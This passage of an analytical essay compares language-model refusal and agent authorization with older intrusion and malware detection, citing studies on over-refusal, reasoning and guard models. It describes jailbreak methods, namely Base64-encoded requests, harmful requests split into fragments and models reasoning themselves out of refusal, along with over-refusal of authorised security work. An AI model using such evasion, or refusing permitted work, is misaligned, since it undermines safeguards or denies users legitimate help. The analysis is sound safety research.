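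$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R, \qquad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own administrative access to answer.

Prompt injection does not fit this formula as well. An email might contain an instruction for an agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and the user does have permission to read that inbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a variant in which untrusted content causes the agent to use the user's authority. Detecting it requires checking both who delegated the task and where the text that prompted the action came from.

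Hardy's solution is harder to apply inside a language model. A compiler's programmer can decide which capability each line of code uses, but a model that holds several capabilities may use the wrong one because of text it has read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process instructions and data as one series of tokens. He thinks developers can reduce this risk but probably never remove it. One suggestion is to lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger is allowed to use.

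The confused deputy does not explain the direct requests in RedCode and CIBER. A user who asks an agent to delete the list of user accounts may own the machine. The agent is then using the right person's authority for a destructive purpose, and if it should have refused, its mistake was about the harm.

With trained refusal, the same model judges instructions and carries them out, so the comparison with a detector that misinterprets what its target interprets correctly fails. The comparison still applies to syntax filters and other checks that run separately from the agent's model.

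### Harm that depends on permission

Demonstrating that an attack works can be a crime or a paid job, depending on the network. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, point out that a chatbot should often refuse to give details that an authorised security agent needs. They call a refusal "context-poor" when the model bases it only on the text of the prompt.

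Researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to detect Anderson's masqueraders, who use someone else's account. For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected the commands that about 70 people used on Unix computers. They chose 50 people as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders. They used each target's first 5,000 commands as training data, divided the later commands into blocks of 100, and inserted blocks from the masqueraders at random.

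The masqueraders' commands came from their own ordinary work, so no command had to be harmful in itself. The data left out arguments, such as file names, to protect the users' privacy, so six methods had to detect the change of person from command names alone.

| Method | What it looks for | Normal blocks flagged | Masquerader blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user and rare among others | 1.4% | 60.6% |
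| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual pairs of consecutive commands | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer patterns | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly with the user's old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Sequence-Match | Sequences of ten unlike the user's old ones | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Commands that the previous one does not predict | 2.7% | 58.9% |

Masqueraders accounted for 4.74% of the data. Even for the method that missed the fewest, the share of alarms that were real was only about

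$$\frac{0.0474 \times 0.693}{0.0474 \times 0.693 + 0.9526 \times 0.067} \approx 34\%$$

On most real systems, impostors would be rarer and this share lower. But Schonlau and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by using ordinary users as masqueraders. A real intruder might behave more strangely and so be easier to detect. They concluded that none of the methods could sensibly be a system's only defence.

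Permission is harder to infer from commands than identity. An impostor may depart from the account owner's habits. One masquerader in the study, for example, repeated a sequence of three commands that the owner had used separately but never in that order. But a criminal and a hired security tester can run the same commands in the same order, even though only the tester has permission.

Unlike a detector that receives only command names, a language model can consider a user's claim to have permission. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending computers in an organised competition. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these mentions, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to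 13.7%, so the mentions themselves seem to have made the models more likely to refuse.

Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure, but the suspicion may be reasonable. Anyone can claim to have permission, as the 2025 espionage group did. A claim multiplies the odds of an attack by

$$\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{honest request})}$$

If attackers claim to have the network owner's permission more often than honest users do, such a claim should raise the model's estimate that the request is an attack. A defender needs evidence that an attacker can't simply type, such as a record of the owner's consent that software outside the model can verify.

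The comparison holds despite this difference, because intrusion detection systems also had to classify acts whose harm depended on facts missing from their records, and they were only partly successful.

### A refusal that is neither a list nor a profile

Trained refusal comes from examples of both harmful and harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe a common form of this training as minimising

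$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{x \in D_h} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{x \in D_b} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

Here $D_h$ contains harmful requests and $D_b$ harmless ones, $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving the desired response, and $\alpha$ determines how much weight refusals get. Training does not store a list of forbidden strings or set a permitted distance from normal. Spam filters and other classifiers also learn from both kinds of example, so the division between misuse and anomaly detection already left some methods out.

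In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offer "mismatched generalization" as an explanation of where trained refusal fails. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous variety of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may be able to carry out a request in a form that its safety training did not cover.

Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools someone would need to cut down a stop sign, but it answered when asked the same question in Base64, an encoding that makes text look unreadable. The model had presumably learned to read Base64 from its general training data but never learned to refuse requests written in it.

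A signature scanner misses an encoded virus because it can't read the encoding, whereas the attack on Claude worked because the model could read the encoded question.

Mismatched generalization can make a model more vulnerable to either descriptions or code, depending on its safety training. If that training contained many dangerous commands but few step-by-step descriptions of them, descriptions would get through more often, as in CIBER. Code would get through more often, as in CodeAttack, if the training contained many harmful requests in English but few inside unfinished programs. Ba and colleagues suggest that current defences "overfit to recognizable code syntax", which covers only the first case. Mismatched generalization is also consistent with the large differences between models, since their developers may have trained them on different examples.

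This flexibility is also a weakness, because a researcher who doesn't know what was in the training data can make the explanation fit almost any result afterwards. Wei and colleagues propose a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. CIBER's demand for strict obedience may have exploited this conflict.

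Xue and colleagues could test what refusal training does because they controlled the data. They removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, for instance, became one about retrieving documents legally. They then reworded each harmless request three ways, each further from the original. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused them before and after safety training with $\alpha = 0.2$.

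| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Much more general | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusal spread to harmless requests and weakened as the requests became less like the training examples, but it did not depend on alarming words alone. The model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems when its training included a standard collection of harmless examples, but only 1.0% with 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. These models are small and their training was unusually heavy-handed, so commercial models may behave differently.

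In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 harmful requests each. They gave the requests either whole or divided into two, three or four incomplete fragments. The final instruction always only asked the model to describe the procedure that the facts implied.

When the models received the whole request with no other text around it, no response fully achieved the harmful aim. With fragments, the overall share of safe responses fell to between 52% and 60%. It varied widely by model, from 7–9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 90–93% for GPT-oss-120b. Incomplete harmful answers also counted as safe, so the models may have refused less often than these figures suggest.

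The models' unsafe responses do not seem to come from an inability to combine fragments. When the researchers scattered fragments of requests through long book passages, GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of the harmless requests but responded safely to only 40% to 53% of comparable harmful ones. The method resembles packet fragmentation, but here the detector can usually reassemble the message and still often lets it through.

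Mismatched generalization predicts this, but every request was in words, so the study does not explain the gap between words and code. A direct test would train one model to refuse certain operations using only code examples and another using only descriptions, then give both models both forms. If mismatched generalization is the cause, each model should be worse at refusing the form it was not trained on.

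Other evidence suggests that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied code models that had learned from harmful examples. The models complied with harmful requests even though their internal states still clearly indicated that the requests were harmful. Some also began with a preference for refusing that did not last through the response.

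Keywords still matter. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the others. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words and that these requests accounted for about 13% of refusals. Most of the other refusals must have another cause.

Because of this difference, trained refusal is not simply a signature detector. It still resembles one in a limited way, since a system that learns from examples of attacks is likely to miss some attacks in unfamiliar forms, even when it can understand them.

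### Reasoning about purpose

The comparison may make the defender's position look worse than it is, because a language model can be used to assess why someone wants to delete a file, which a signature engine can't do. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise an attacker can use abilities of the model that the mechanism lacks. A check that uses a strong language model comes closer to that standard than a list of commands does.

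More reasoning can make a model's responses much safer. Fu and colleagues found that when requests were split into fragments within long texts, GPT-oss-120b responded safely in 12% of cases with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. In a separate analysis of GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning, the share of cases in which the model combined the fragments but failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%.

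Semantics-aware malware detectors had already begun to match a program's effects. Intrusion detection relied on operators to decide whether an alarm had an innocent explanation, and a language model could do some of that work much faster.

Take Axelsson's imaginary site, where an operator receives about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. Suppose a model correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. On average, that leaves five false alarms and 1.8 real ones, so the share that are real rises from 2% to

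$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 5} \approx 26\%$$

These error rates are assumptions, and an attacker could try to influence them by writing text that persuades the model to dismiss an alarm.

Reasoning can also weaken a model's safety training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or programming, could reason themselves out of refusing plainly harmful requests.

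A language model that judges safety may rely on surface patterns, much as a signature engine does. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined guard models, which check other models' responses. In one training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". A guard could therefore learn that an apology or a refusal phrase means the response is safe, whatever else it contains. The worst guard scored 37.7% on a measure of sensitivity to such phrases, compared with 0.7% for control phrases.

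Making a model more cautious can bring back the false alarms that limited anomaly detection. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model before and after a safety training method called SafePATH. The model's rate of safe responses to divided requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3%, but its rate of refusing harmless requests also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2%.

The comparison is limited because a model can reason about a request's purpose. If the request contains evidence of harm, the model can recognise some harmful operations that no signature describes.
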